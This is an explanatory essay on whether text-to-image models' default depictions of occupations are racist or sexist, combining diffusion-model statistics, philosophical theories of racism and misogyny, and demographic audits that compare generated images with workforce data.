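# Are an image model's most likely outputs racist or misogynist, or is the problem only in the data?

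## How an image model decides who a nurse or a lawyer looks like

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E or Google's Imagen, turns a written description into a picture. Since about 2022, the best of these models have produced pictures that can pass for photographs, and people use them in advertising, teaching and design. The description a user types is called the prompt, and it usually leaves many details open. A prompt for "a nurse" or "a lawyer" doesn't specify the person's sex, age or race, but the model still has to draw somebody. The model's default is the mix of people it draws over many images when the prompt leaves such details open.

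When a prompt doesn't specify race or gender, an image model often draws mostly one kind of person, and people disagree about whether that makes the model racist or sexist. Suppose a user types "a lawyer" ten times and gets ten white men. She concludes that the model is racist and sexist. A colleague answers that the result is only statistics, because a program has no opinion of women, and if most of the lawyers pictured on the web are white men, most of the lawyers it draws will be too.

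Other people have taken both positions. Science News Explores, in *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, described Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in various jobs as "both racist and sexist". In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, the programmer Dan Luu recounts a dispute about an Asian student at MIT who gave a photo of herself to an image service, Playground AI, and asked for a professional LinkedIn portrait. The portrait came back with a white face and blue eyes. Commenters replied, in almost the same words as the colleague, that "image AI doesn't have an opinion" and that stock photos of professionals mostly show white people anyway.

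### From captioned pictures to new ones

Developers train an image model on a very large collection of pictures, mostly from the web, each paired with a caption, the text that accompanied it. One open collection, LAION-5B, holds more than five billion pairs.

Most current systems are diffusion models, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they are trained. The program adds random noise, like television static, to a training picture. A neural network receives the noisy picture x, the noise level t and a numerical version of the caption c, and estimates the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to lower the average squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the network's estimate. When the noise is heavy, the picture contains little information, so the caption matters more. If most pictures captioned "lawyer" show men in dark suits, an estimate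 that leans towards men in dark suits will have a lower error on average, whether or not that lean is fair.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, generated from a random number called the seed. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the image, and the program removes a little of it. Repeating this a few dozen times produces a picture. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, so testers control the seeds. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used the same 20 seeds for every occupation across four versions of Stable Diffusion, so that chance differences in the starting noise would not be mistaken for differences between models.

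Training therefore leaves the model with something like a probability for every possible picture, given a prompt. This is the learned distribution. It contains no entry reading "lawyer: male". The probability of a woman is a sum: add up the probabilities of all the pictures in which a viewer would see a woman. (The depicted lawyer does not exist and has no identity to get wrong, so researchers speak of perceived gender and perceived race.)

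An image model's training data can be partly the developer's work, because developers sometimes replace the captions that came with pictures from the web. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, recounts that the makers of DALL-E 3 suspected that inaccurate captions had made earlier models bad at following prompts. They trained a separate captioning program and used it to re-caption the training pictures.

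### What the prompt leaves out

In English, a writer can mention a lawyer without indicating the lawyer's sex, but a photograph of the lawyer's face usually indicates it. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, treat this as one instance of a general mismatch between words and pictures. A sentence can also omit where the light comes from, what counts as breakfast, or which side of the car the steering wheel is on, but depicting these things requires a choice about each. When a prompt omits such details, they argue, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data. Their example is "a boss addressing workers", for which a model might well produce a boss who looks male.

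They describe two ways to avoid choosing what the person looks like. A system can draw a picture as vague as the prompt, such as a stick figure or a person seen from behind, or it can return a set of pictures that covers the range of people the prompt allows. Neither removes the choice entirely. Few people who ask for a lawyer want a stick figure, and somebody has to decide which people a varied set includes and in what proportions.

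Sometimes another program determines what the person will look like before the image model starts. Brookings, the think tank, tested DALL-E 3 in the spring of 2024 and found that it first expanded a short prompt into a long one. "Generate a banana" became a description of a ripe banana on a white background. If the expanded prompt for "a lawyer" describes a woman, that text determines the lawyer's sex before the image model runs.

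A default therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so an accusation against "image models" in general is too broad to judge. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports on six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with 100 images for each combination of hospital profession and prompt wording. Adding a word such as "corporate" or "beautiful" changed the balance of men and women considerably in three of the models but hardly at all in Qwen-Image. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared five models. Four drew mostly female nurses and most drew mainly male CEOs, but DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in several roles and drew predominantly Asian people.

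### What "most likely" means

People often say that a model returns its most likely output. It does not, and the difference matters for the charge.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put women at 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. If a model's learned distribution for "a nurse" has the same share, a program that samples faithfully from it will draw about 87 women and 13 men in 100 images. The number of women will vary by chance, but will nearly always fall between 80 and 94. A program that always picked the more likely sex would draw 100 women.

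The results of the two rules differ much more for lawyers. According to FRED's *Employed full time* series, 391,000 women and 460,000 men worked full time as employed lawyers in the United States in 2024, so women were about 46% of the total. Sampling faithfully from that share would give about 46 women in 100 images, while always choosing the likelier sex would give none.

Image models sample their outputs rather than choosing the most probable picture. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered generation towards the pictures to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. They got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurs, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned such pictures in practice, although they were far more probable under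 the model than the ones it did return.

The nurse example shows how this can happen. If a model draws 100 nurses, each with an 87% chance of being a woman, the single most probable sequence is 100 women in a row, which comes up about once in 1.1 million attempts. Any particular sequence with 13 men is even less probable, but there are so many such sequences that you normally get one with about 13 men. Similarly, any one detailed photograph of a lawyer is very improbable, but there are vastly more detailed photographs than blank rectangles.

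An image model's most likely output is a blank or blurred image that depicts nobody, so the claim that this output is racist is literally false. The user means that white men make up too large a share of the people in the model's default images, which is a claim about proportions.

One picture therefore proves very little. When the Boston Globe asked Playground AI's chief executive about the student's portrait, he asked whether a single roll of 1 shows that a die is loaded. One roll can't show that, but repeated rolls can. Luu, who is of Vietnamese descent, repeated the test with his own profile photo, and of four results, three looked European and one was ambiguous. The ten pictures of lawyers can be checked in a similar way. If each had a 54% chance of showing a man, ten men in a row would turn up about once in 500 tries. If the chance were 95%, they would turn up about three times in five.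 So the ten pictures are good evidence that the model leans strongly towards men, but they can't show whether it would ever draw a woman.

Sampling does not guarantee that the images match anything outside the model. The learned distribution may differ from the workforce, and the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the program pushes an image towards the prompt, can shift the proportions again. Women are 82% of American social workers, yet Gupta and Brown found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only 22% of them as women. The model was therefore neither copying the workforce, which would have given 82%, nor always drawing the more common sex, which would have given 100%.

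### Bias and prejudice

The user and her colleague would both call the model "biased" but mean different things. In the statistical sense, a bias is a departure from a reference, the proportion chosen for comparison. If all ten pictures of lawyers show men, the proportion of men is 46 percentage points above their share among employed American lawyers and 50 points above an equal split. If 90% of the training pictures of lawyers showed men, it would be only 10 points above the training data. The choice of reference can also determine whether there is a bias at all. If 87 of 100 pictured nurses are women, the proportion matches the workforce but is 37 points above an equal split. "Skew" is the neutral word for an uneven proportion, before anyone has chosen a reference or passed judgement.

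Prejudice is a hostile or demeaning attitude towards a group or, in a wider use of the word, a wrong done to its members. Prejudice and statistical bias can each occur without the other. Another tester of professor portraits noticed that nearly every professor wore glasses, which probably departs from the real proportion but does little harm. And if a country barred women from practising law, a model that drew only male lawyers would match the country's workforce exactly, but the workforce would be all male because of prejudice.

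Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, tries to connect the two senses. He starts from a dictionary definition of bias as "an inclination or predisposition for or against something" and turns it into a formula:

B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

Here P(o) is how probable each output is before the system takes account of its input, P(o | a) is how probable it is given the input a, and D measures how far the two differ. A system that ignores its input has D = 0 and infinite bias. The LinkedIn portrait fits this definition well, since the student's photo showed what she looked like and the output did not match it. The lawyer prompt fits less well because it contains nothing about sex for the model to ignore, so the complaint has to be about which sex the model shows by default.

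Resnik stresses that bias in this sense is neither good nor bad, and that the harm comes from using information that ought not to be used. He gives the example of a nurse. Nurses work in healthcare by definition, and they often wear blue at work, which is a harmless fact about the present day. A nurse is also statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a guest who assumes that the woman in the dress is the nurse has done something wrong. Resnik argues that a language model learns all three associations in the same way and has no basis for telling them apart. He is writing about text, but his argument also applies to image models, because their training error doesn't distinguish between these kinds of association either.

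### Three positions

If being racist means believing, feeling or intending something, an image model's learned distribution cannot be racist, because it does none of these. Asked whether an algorithm can be racist, a 2019 article in Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, answers "No, the machine has no opinion." Another Mind Matters article that year adds that there is nobody "in there" to notice that an answer is wrong. This argument is hard to fault as a claim about minds, and it rules out the suggestion that the model dislikes women. But people also call laws, jokes and posters racist without thinking that these things have feelings, and whether they are right to do so depends on what racism is.

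According to the data-only view, a model's biased outputs are caused entirely by its training data. Nobody programmed the model to draw white men. The training procedure rewards a close match to the pictures it gets, and the same procedure with different pictures would produce different lawyers. The blog post *Are AI image generators biased?* says "The math is indifferent", so bias in the output must come from bias in the input. In *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, the philosopher Matthew Silk (2024) writes that the absence of a female CEO "is not the algorithm's fault, it simply reflects what it sees". When the video company Kapwing found that AI video tools over-represented white lawyers and male judges, its spokesman told Lawyers Weekly that the disparity probably came from the training data.

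The data-only view is attractive because evidence could refute it. If a model's output is more skewed than its training pictures for comparable text, which this section calls amplification, then something besides the data is contributing. The blog post goes too far when it adds that image generators cannot help matching reality. They learn from a collection of pictures, which can differ from the world. Blaming the data also doesn't clear the developer, who chose the pictures and may have rewritten the captions.

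*The probabilities, or the product built on them, carry or add prejudice.* This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim that the probabilities carry prejudice accepts that the data is the cause but denies that this excuses anything. Resnik holds that a model built to reproduce what people write will reproduce their stereotypes along with their grammar, so "There is no bug to be fixed here." Luu does call it a bug. He compares it to a garage's chatbot that turns every request for winter tyres into an oil change because oil changes are the most common appointment. Nobody would accept that explanation as a reason to leave the chatbot alone. The comparison works best for the LinkedIn portrait, where the user had supplied her face. It is weaker for "a lawyer", because any single picture of a lawyer, including one of a white man, satisfies the request, so the failure shows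 only over many images.

The data-only view is wrong if the system adds prejudice, meaning that the model, its settings or the product around it make the skew worse than it was in the pictures. Only measurement can settle whether they do. The user's colleague could be right about the data and still be wrong to reject the "carry" claim. Even if he is right to reject it, measurements could show that the system adds prejudice.

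A fair judge of the charge would take the questions in this order, since the later ones are hard to answer without the earlier:

1. What does the accuser mean by racist or misogynist: an attitude, a wrong done to people, or something else?
2. What does this system draw, for this prompt, over many images?
3. How does that compare with a stated reference, such as the workforce?
4. How much of the skew was in the training pictures, and how much did the model, its settings or the product add?
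5. If the default matches the real proportions, does that excuse it?
6. What do the pictures do to the people who look at them?
7. What should change, and who should change it?

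## What it means to call an image default racist or misogynist

The user who called her ten pictures of white male lawyers racist and sexist could have meant that someone behind the pictures looks down on women and black people, that the pictures repeat a false belief about who practises law, or that they help keep the profession unequal. Philosophers have developed each of these ideas into a theory of racism, and the theories lead to different conclusions about the same pictures.

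Suppose a tester asks a model for "a lawyer" 100 times, and 95 of the pictures appear to show white men. The developer didn't intend this, and nobody at the company has a view about who ought to practise law. These last two facts are close to a full defence under some theories of racism and misogyny but hardly matter under others.

### Ill will and disregard

Jorge Garcia's article "The Heart of Racism" (1996) sets one of the strictest tests for racism. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Garcia considers an action racist if the agent tries to injure people because of the race she assigns to them, or if she disregards their interests because of their race and so fails to take care not to injure them. In a weaker sense, an action is also racist if it comes from a belief that she holds largely because she dislikes people of that race.

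A program has no will, so an image model can't be racist in any of these ways, though the people who built it can. A developer shows racist disregard if he checks whether portraits of white users come out right but skips the check for black users because he doesn't care how they fare. If he checks nobody's portraits, the results for black users may be just as bad, but he is only careless. So an accuser who relies on Garcia needs evidence about the people who built the model, such as an email or a test they decided not to run, and more pictures of lawyers won't provide it.

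Garcia extends his account beyond persons. In *A Volitional Account of Racist Beliefs, Contamination, and Objects* (2018), he clarifies his "infection" model, in which racism spreads outwards from people's attitudes. On this model, an editor who excludes black lawyers from a photo library out of contempt produces a racist library. A training set is harder to judge, because contempt probably shaped some of its pictures but commercial habit shaped many more, and it isn't obvious how much infection would make the whole collection racist.

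The philosopher Tommie Shelby objects that people can take part in racial oppression without any ill will. Hernandez's *The Racial Veil* goes further, drawing on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer. Fanon describes white people who talked down to black people and, when challenged, said they had meant no offence. He replied that this "absence of will", their casualness, was the insult. This is a good objection to Garcia, but it gives less support to a charge against the model, because Fanon's speakers could have paid attention and didn't bother. The same may be true of a developer who never looked at the model's images of lawyers, but it can't be true of the model.

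### Belief and ideology

Kwame Anthony Appiah's essay "Racisms" (1990) starts from what racists believe. He defines racialism as the belief that people inherit racial essences that explain their character and intellect as well as their looks. According to Oxford University Press's summary, he thinks racialism is false but not in itself immoral. Extrinsic racists use supposed moral or intellectual differences between races to justify discrimination. Intrinsic racists value one race above another for its own sake, so correcting their factual beliefs doesn't help much. Appiah's later lecture *What Is Racism?* (2024) describes racism as an ideology of racial essences and superiority, expressed in feelings and institutional practices.

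An image model has no theory of racial essences. A racially lopsided set of lawyer pictures could result from people holding such a theory, if it influenced who became a lawyer and whom photographers chose to picture. It could also result from a photographer using the same three people repeatedly. Applying Appiah's account therefore requires knowing the history of the pictures.

Shelby also calls racism an ideology, but he focuses more on what the beliefs do. He defines it as "a set of misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes" about race whose wide acceptance helps to maintain unjust relations. People who act on these beliefs behave in a racist way even if they wish everyone well. Ballivian (2021), in *Defining Racism*, summarises the difference from Garcia by saying that Shelby places racism in the head, not the heart. According to an extract of the account on the blog Pink Scare (2010),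 the idea of biological race served to justify slavery and colonial rule, and later helped to justify segregation and a labour market divided by race.

Thousands of pictures of lawyers could help to spread an ideology if they mislead people about who practises law and the false impression helps to keep others out, though no single picture is itself an ideology. A model that draws 95 men in every 100 lawyers misleads viewers about the sex ratio if they take its pictures as a guide to the American profession, where nearly half of employed lawyers are women. Shelby's word "misleading" would be much harder to apply if the profession really were 95% white men.

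Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, doubts that racist beliefs are enough to explain racial inequality, since something still has to explain why so many people hold them. People can also keep an unjust practice going for different reasons, and those reasons can change over decades while the practice stays much the same. She adds that two people arguing about whether some behaviour is "slutty" have different beliefs but share the concept, and the concept may be the real problem. This matters for image models because an association between "lawyer" and white men can persist in pictures even if nobody believes that lawyers ought to be white men.

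### Institutions and structures

People often credit the idea of racism without racists to *Black Power*, by Kwame Ture (then known as Stokely Carmichael) and Hamilton (1967). Their best-known example compares two causes of death in Birmingham, Alabama. Most of society deplored the bombing of a black church by white terrorists, which killed children. But few people called it racism when five hundred black babies died in the city each year for lack of food, shelter and medical care, because no identifiable person had killed them. Ture and Hamilton called this institutional racism.

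Their definition is narrower than its reputation suggests, though. They define racism as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", and say institutional racism relies on anti-black attitudes throughout society. An unintended skew in a model's default images doesn't meet that definition by itself. A critic would have to show that the skew is part of a larger arrangement sustained by people's sense of superiority.

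Haslanger defines racism without reference to a purpose, as a web of connected practices that unjustly disadvantage certain groups, such as segregated housing, biased hiring and unequal schooling. Shared meanings guide these practices, and the results then appear to confirm the meanings. In her words, "We learn about race" and what different races supposedly deserve "by looking around us." She says that explaining racism by ideology alone is like explaining a room's steady temperature by the number on the thermostat, without mentioning the heating.

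Haslanger's account covers artefacts as well as laws and habits, so it can cover pictures. It also makes whether something is unjust depend on its context. She imagines a city that spaces six public swimming pools evenly. The spacing is unfair because the poor live crowded together in one corner, while many households in the north have their own pools. Similarly, a default of showing lawyers as white men could be part of an unjust structure in a country that long kept other people out of law, but a harmless oddity in a country that never did.

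Critics of structural accounts usually complain that they make too many things racist. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on whether algorithms themselves can be biased, describes two cases that help test this complaint. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting did no harm there, because those students had the same desks and lighting as everyone else. She thinks the school boards, however, arguably did discriminate by race. Someone who wants "racist" to imply a racist cause would say that the pupils had bad luck and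 that the boards should have fixed it quickly.

Shelby distinguishes intrinsic racism, where an institution is racist because of how it is set up, from extrinsic racism, where it is racist because of its effects. César Cabezas accepts that effects can be enough but thinks Shelby misdescribes how those effects must be connected to racist ideology. D. C. Matthew (2024), in *Against 'institutional racism'*, accepts intrinsic racism but argues against calling an institution racist because of its unequal effects. Cabezas and Matthew would both call an image service racist if it had a rule against drawing black judges. The lawyer default has no such rule behind it, so Matthew's objections apply to it.

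### Can a thing be racist?

Some recent work addresses objects and software directly. *Oppressive Things*, by Liao and Huebner, begins with an automatic soap dispenser that worked for a white hotel guest but did not work for his black friend. The sensor relied on reflected infrared light, and darker skin reflects less of it. The paper's main example, Kodak's "Shirley card", is closer to image generation. For many years photo labs adjusted their colours using this picture of a woman with ivory skin, brown hair and red lipstick. If Shirley looked right, the labs assumed that everybody's prints would, and darker skin often came out badly.

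Liao and Huebner answer the colleague's reply that this is only statistical bias with a series of cases. A bent coin is biased, but nobody minds. A slot machine is also biased, and a business uses it to take money from players. If a casino put that machine where it would take money from one racial group in particular, the same bias would matter much more. Scissors designed with right-handers as the norm would be oppressive in a society that also persecuted left-handers. The same statistical tendency can matter more or less depending on how it connects with the way people treat one another.

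Liao and Huebner then give three conditions for a racist thing. It must be biased in the same direction as the rest of a racist system, that system must have helped to produce it, and it must in turn help to shape racist thoughts or institutions. The last condition excludes a racist ornament forgotten in an attic, which still expresses contempt but no longer has any effect. Kodak's film did have an effect, as the photographer Syreeta McFadden came to hate photographing brown skin on colour film and began to avoid group photos. Since a thing can meet the conditions more or less fully, they treat racism in things as a matter of degree.

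The 95 pictures of white male lawyers in our example are biased in the direction the definition requires, and an unequal profession plausibly helped to produce them. Whether they also shape what people think is an empirical question. Pictures that one tester made and deleted would probably not meet that condition, but the default images of a product with millions of users might.

In *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, Lin and Huang (2025) extend the idea to AI systems, which can treat one group as normal through their content, performance or style. The lawyer default concerns content. The Asian student's LinkedIn portrait is better understood as a failure of performance, because the service worked worse for her. Lin and Huang think the effects are more worrying when many systems behave alike, when people assume the systems are neutral, and when their use is spreading. They also argue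 that a system can be oppressive even if it benefits the people it oppresses.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, likewise use structural theories to deal with algorithms that discriminate without any information about race. Their approach is useful for the lawyer prompt, which mentions neither race nor sex. According to Soprana's (2024) review, Arshin Adib-Moghaddam's book *Is Artificial Intelligence Racist?* traces racism in algorithms to Enlightenment ideologies. Such a history can explain why a skew exists but, as the example of the ornament in the attic shows, it can't establish what the skew does today.

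### Disrespect and demeaning treatment

In "Racism as Disrespect" (2009), Joshua Glasgow tried to cover all these cases with one definition: something is racist if and only if it is disrespectful towards members of a racial group as members of that group. This would explain why hatred, insults and theories of inferiority all count as racist. Pierce, in *Structural Racism, Institutional Agency, and Disrespect*, finds the definition less convincing for structures and argues that structural racism is a matter of injustice instead.

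The lawyer default shows the difficulty. Pictures that gave every black lawyer a stereotyped face would be disrespectful in an ordinary sense. The default pictures don't insult anyone, since the people with a complaint aren't in them. Leaving someone out can also be disrespectful, as when someone is left off a guest list, but in that case the person who wrote the list could have added the name.

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) offers an account that better fits images with no author. She argues that treating groups differently is wrong when it demeans one of them, which means treating its members as having lower worth while being in a position to put them down. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society, even if the person doing it doesn't intend that meaning. Leaving women out of a hundred pictures of lawyers has a meaning that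 leaving out left-handed people does not, because law schools and courts once deliberately excluded women.

But Hellman's account applies only if the pattern reaches an audience, for example through many users who each see a few pictures and post them online. Someone who types "a lawyer" once and gets one white man hasn't received a demeaning message, and the tester who looks at all 100 pictures may be the only person who ever sees the pattern.

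### The case for using the word less

Lawrence Blum, in *"I'm Not a Racist, But..."* (2002), thinks people use "racist" for too many different wrongs. He would reserve it for treating a racial group as inferior and for hating it. In one of his examples, a nine-year-old white footballer called to a black teammate, "Boy, pass the ball over here", and a parent all but accused the child of racism. "Boy" has an ugly history as a way to address black men, but the child almost certainly meant nothing by it. Blum wants people to call something racially insensitive or unjust when that is what they mean. If every racial ill is called racism, he argues, people can no longer see what is wrong in each case, and the word loses its force.

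Under Blum's proposal, if a model shows lawyers as white by default and nobody intended it, that is probably a racial ill and probably not racist. This description is appealing in practice because a developer who hears "your model under-represents black lawyers" knows what to look at.

Liao and Hansen, in *'Extremely Racist' and 'Incredibly Sexist'*, checked large collections of text to see how people use "racist" and "sexist". They conclude that critics such as Blum are wrong about the history, because people already use "racist" broadly and the critics are the ones trying to narrow its meaning. People also use the word in degrees, as the paper's title shows, so a speaker can call a set of pictures slightly racist without comparing it to a lynching. In *Measuring conceptual inflation*, Hansen and Liao (2024) add that anyone who thinks the word is inflating ought to measure it, as economists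 do with prices. This is a good answer to the claim about usage, but it doesn't address Blum's advice that a more exact word is often more useful.

### Sexism and misogyny

An image model can't be misogynist if misogyny means hatred of women, as many dictionaries define it. The philosopher Kate Manne rejects that definition in *Down Girl* (2017). Jezebel's *Philosopher Kate Manne on 'Himpathy'* quotes her view that misogyny's essence lies in "its social function, not its psychological nature". In her definitions, which Working Library's *Lab coats and witch hunts* reproduces, sexism justifies a male-dominated order, and misogyny is the "law enforcement" branch that polices women who break its rules. For example, a theory that women lack the temperament to lead is sexist, while a campaign of threats against a woman who does lead is misogynist.

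Image models often draw CEOs as men. On Manne's definitions, this looks like sexism rather than misogyny, because no woman is threatened or put back in her place. According to The Nation, Manne thinks sexism works by "naturalizing sex differences," and a viewer who sees only male CEOs may come to find male leadership natural. People often accept an arrangement because they have never seen another, so pictures can make male leadership seem justified even though they offer no argument for it.

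Unrequested sexualised pictures are a better candidate for misogyny. Suppose a woman uploads a photo, asks to appear as an astronaut, and gets a picture of herself in underwear, which presents her as sexually available rather than competent. Manne argues that a male-dominated order expects women to supply men with attention, admiration and care. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, she objects to men who tell women they don't know to smile, because they act as if a stranger's face were theirs to arrange. Undressing the woman in her picture similarly treats her body as someone else's to arrange.

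Even so, Manne's sense of misogyny fits only partly, because it falls mainly on women who step out of line. If a model shows female judges and generals undressed more often than female nurses, its output resembles punishment. If it shows all women undressed about equally often, "sexist" or "objectifying" is more exact. A tester could check this by comparing a few hundred pictures across these prompts.

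The reviewer in Boston Review complains that Manne is less concerned with how people think about misogyny than with how they ought to. Anyone who calls something misogynist in Manne's sense should therefore explain the word, because most people will take it to mean that somebody hates women.

### Bias without a mind

Whether something without attitudes can be biased is a separate question from whether it can be racist. Gabbrielle Johnson has given the most developed defence of the view that it can be biased. On her functional account, a bias is whatever leads from information about someone's social group to a stereotyped conclusion. A person can reach such a conclusion without explicitly thinking the stereotype. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that machine learning programs do this too. In both people and programs, bias can emerge from "seemingly innocuous patterns of information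 processing", which makes it hard to notice and correct.

This answers anyone who defends an image model on the ground that it contains no entry reading "lawyer: male". On a functional account the missing entry proves nothing, because the network moves from "lawyer" to a male face as reliably as if the entry were there. (The direction differs from Johnson's usual cases, in which the group comes first and the conclusion about the person follows. Here the job comes first and the program supplies the group.)

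A functional account of bias is also very broad. Liao and Huebner, who adopt a version of it, count anything that reliably favours one class of outcomes as biased, which includes a bent coin and a model that puts glasses on every professor. Showing that a model is biased in this sense therefore leaves open whether the bias matters.

Stinson instead objects that Johnson considers only programs that learn from biased data and so misses bias in algorithms themselves. She cites k-means, a standard method that divides points into k clusters and places the centres to minimise the total distance between the points and their centres. If k = 2 and the data contain one large, spread-out group and one small group far away, both centres can end up inside the large group, because that lowers the total most. The method then treats the small group as outliers. This bias comes from the decision to minimise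 a total, in which a large group counts for more, and it can arise even when the data were collected fairly. Ghadiri and colleagues fixed it by changing that decision. The example shows that an algorithm can be a source of bias, but not that any image model is biased for this reason.

Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, a definition that covers judges, referees, coins and dice. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense, for departures from genuine norms such as a referee's impartiality, from an innocent sense, which applies to a biased coin. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing the innocent sense. If Berker is right, the colleague can't call the model biased and say he means it only in the innocent sense.

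Kelly also distinguishes a biased process from a biased outcome. In an example from Public Discourse (2023), someone samples from only one city, which is a biased process, but the outcome is unbiased because the city happens to match the whole country. Similarly, an image model might draw only men when the prompt leaves sex open, while the product around it silently adds "woman" to 46% of lawyer prompts. The pictures would match the American workforce almost exactly, although the model would be just as skewed as before.

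The weakness of Kelly's account for judging a default is that it doesn't supply the norm. People who disagree about whether a default should match the workforce, the training pictures or an equal split will also disagree about whether it is biased, and the definition can't settle that.

A prejudiced person usually has a stereotype, a low opinion of the group, and some resistance to contrary evidence. An image model has something that works like the stereotype, so it is fair to say that the model stereotypes lawyers. There is no good reason to think it has the low opinion, since its training error measures only how well it estimates noise and doesn't rank the people in the pictures. Its weights don't change when a user complains, but that is because training has ended, not because the model resists evidence. Calling the model prejudiced is therefore false if prejudice is an attitude. If prejudice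 can also be a wrong done to people, whether the model is prejudiced depends on whether the pictures wrong anyone.

### One case under each account

The table applies each account to the 95 white male lawyers. The verdicts apply to the pattern across all 100 pictures, assuming as before that nobody intended it.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the lawyer default |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia: ill will or disregard | Someone harms or neglects people because of their race | Not racist, unless contempt infected the data or the design |
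| Appiah: belief | An ideology of racial essences and rank | Racist only if that ideology shaped the pictures |
| Shelby: ideology | Misleading, widespread beliefs that maintain injustice | Not an ideology itself, but may help to spread one |
| Ture and Hamilton: institutions | Subordination by respected institutions, with racist attitudes behind it | Too little on its own |
| Haslanger: structure | Membership of a web of unjust practices | Racist if it helps to keep law white |
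| Liao and Huebner: things | Same direction as a racist system, produced by it, and feeding back into it | Racist to some degree if it affects viewers |
| Glasgow: disrespect | Disrespect for a racial group as such | Doubtful, because it omits people and doesn't insult them |
| Hellman: demeaning | Treating a group as of lower worth, given its history | Wrong if the pattern reaches an audience |
| Blum: narrow use | Hatred, or treating a race as inferior | A racial ill, but probably not racist |
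| Manne: sexism | Justifying or naturalising male dominance | Sexist if it makes a male profession look natural |
| Manne: misogyny | Policing women who break the rules | Not misogynist |
| Johnson: functional bias | A process that works as a stereotype does | Biased |
| Kelly: departure from a norm | A norm, and a systematic departure from it | Biased as to sex if the norm is the workforce or an equal split |

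### What the charge is aimed at

The verdicts can change if the accuser means something other than the pattern. "It's racist" could refer to at least six things, and people who argue about image models often switch between them without noticing.

A charge of racism or misogyny is usually weakest when made against a single image, because one image can't show what the default is. A picture can still demean people by what it contains, as a racist caricature does. Most complaints about defaults are about the pattern across many images.

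Calling the model racist is different from calling a pattern racist, because the same model gives different patterns with different prompts and settings. It ought to mean that the model leans the same way across a reasonable range of them. The product also includes what the company has built around the model, such as prompt rewriting and filters, and can be better or worse than the model alone. In the example with the added word "woman", a charge of sexism would be much stronger against the model than against the product.

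The company is the only one of the six that makes decisions, so Garcia's test fits it best. Its staff can disregard people, and can learn about a skew and leave it uncorrected. How much responsibility follows is as much a question about remedies as about racism. Society is the target Haslanger has in mind and the one the user's colleague prefers. When he points out that most lawyers pictured on the web are white men, he may be agreeing that the profession or its photographers have a problem while denying that the model does.

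In such arguments, Stinson suggests asking separately where a bias is located and who is responsible for it. Her example is an image tool that turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the training faces were mostly white, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He was locating the bias in the data. Even if he was right, someone had chosen those faces, and the people who released the tool could have tested it on a photo of a black man first.

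## Measuring the default and comparing it with the real workforce

To find out whom an image model draws as a scientist, a tester runs a prompt that mentions no sex, race or age, such as "a photo of a scientist", many times with different seeds. A person or a program then labels the people in each picture by perceived gender and race. The tester calculates each group's share, with its margin of error, and compares it with a stated reference, such as government figures on who works as a scientist. If women are 48% of real scientists but 18% of the pictured ones, the workforce gap for women is −30 percentage points.

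Prompts also need careful wording. *Beyond the Prompt*, the study of hospital professions, found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so it used "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. Gupta and Brown used five wordings for each job, including "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", so that the results wouldn't depend on a single phrase.

### How many pictures are enough

The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is

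1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is a group's share of the pictures and n is the number of pictures. At an even split, 100 pictures give a margin of about ±10 points and 10 pictures give ±31. A tester who gets five women in ten pictures therefore can't tell a model that draws women 20% of the time from one that draws them 80% of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of four generated CEOs, all men. Women are 31% of American chief executives in the figures Gupta and Brown use. A model that sampled from that share would produce four men in a row 0.69⁴ = 23% of the time, and a model that drew men 95% of the time would do so 81% of the time. The screenshot is therefore only about 3.6 times as likely to come from the second model as from the first, if both were equally likely to have been used. The ratio is smaller if the person tried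 several times and posted the most striking result.

This margin covers only random variation in the images the model happened to generate. It doesn't cover labelling mistakes or the effect of wording the prompt differently, and either can shift a result by far more than ten points.

### What the main audits found

Several groups compared image models with labour statistics in 2023. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) reported that the software developers in Stable Diffusion's images were more heavily white and male than real American ones. Luccioni and colleagues audited 150 occupations across several models and, in Gupta and Brown's summary, found "pervasive male and white dominance". *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) cites Bloomberg's report that women were 7% of the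 doctors in Stable Diffusion's images but 39% of real doctors. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these results are weak evidence about current products.

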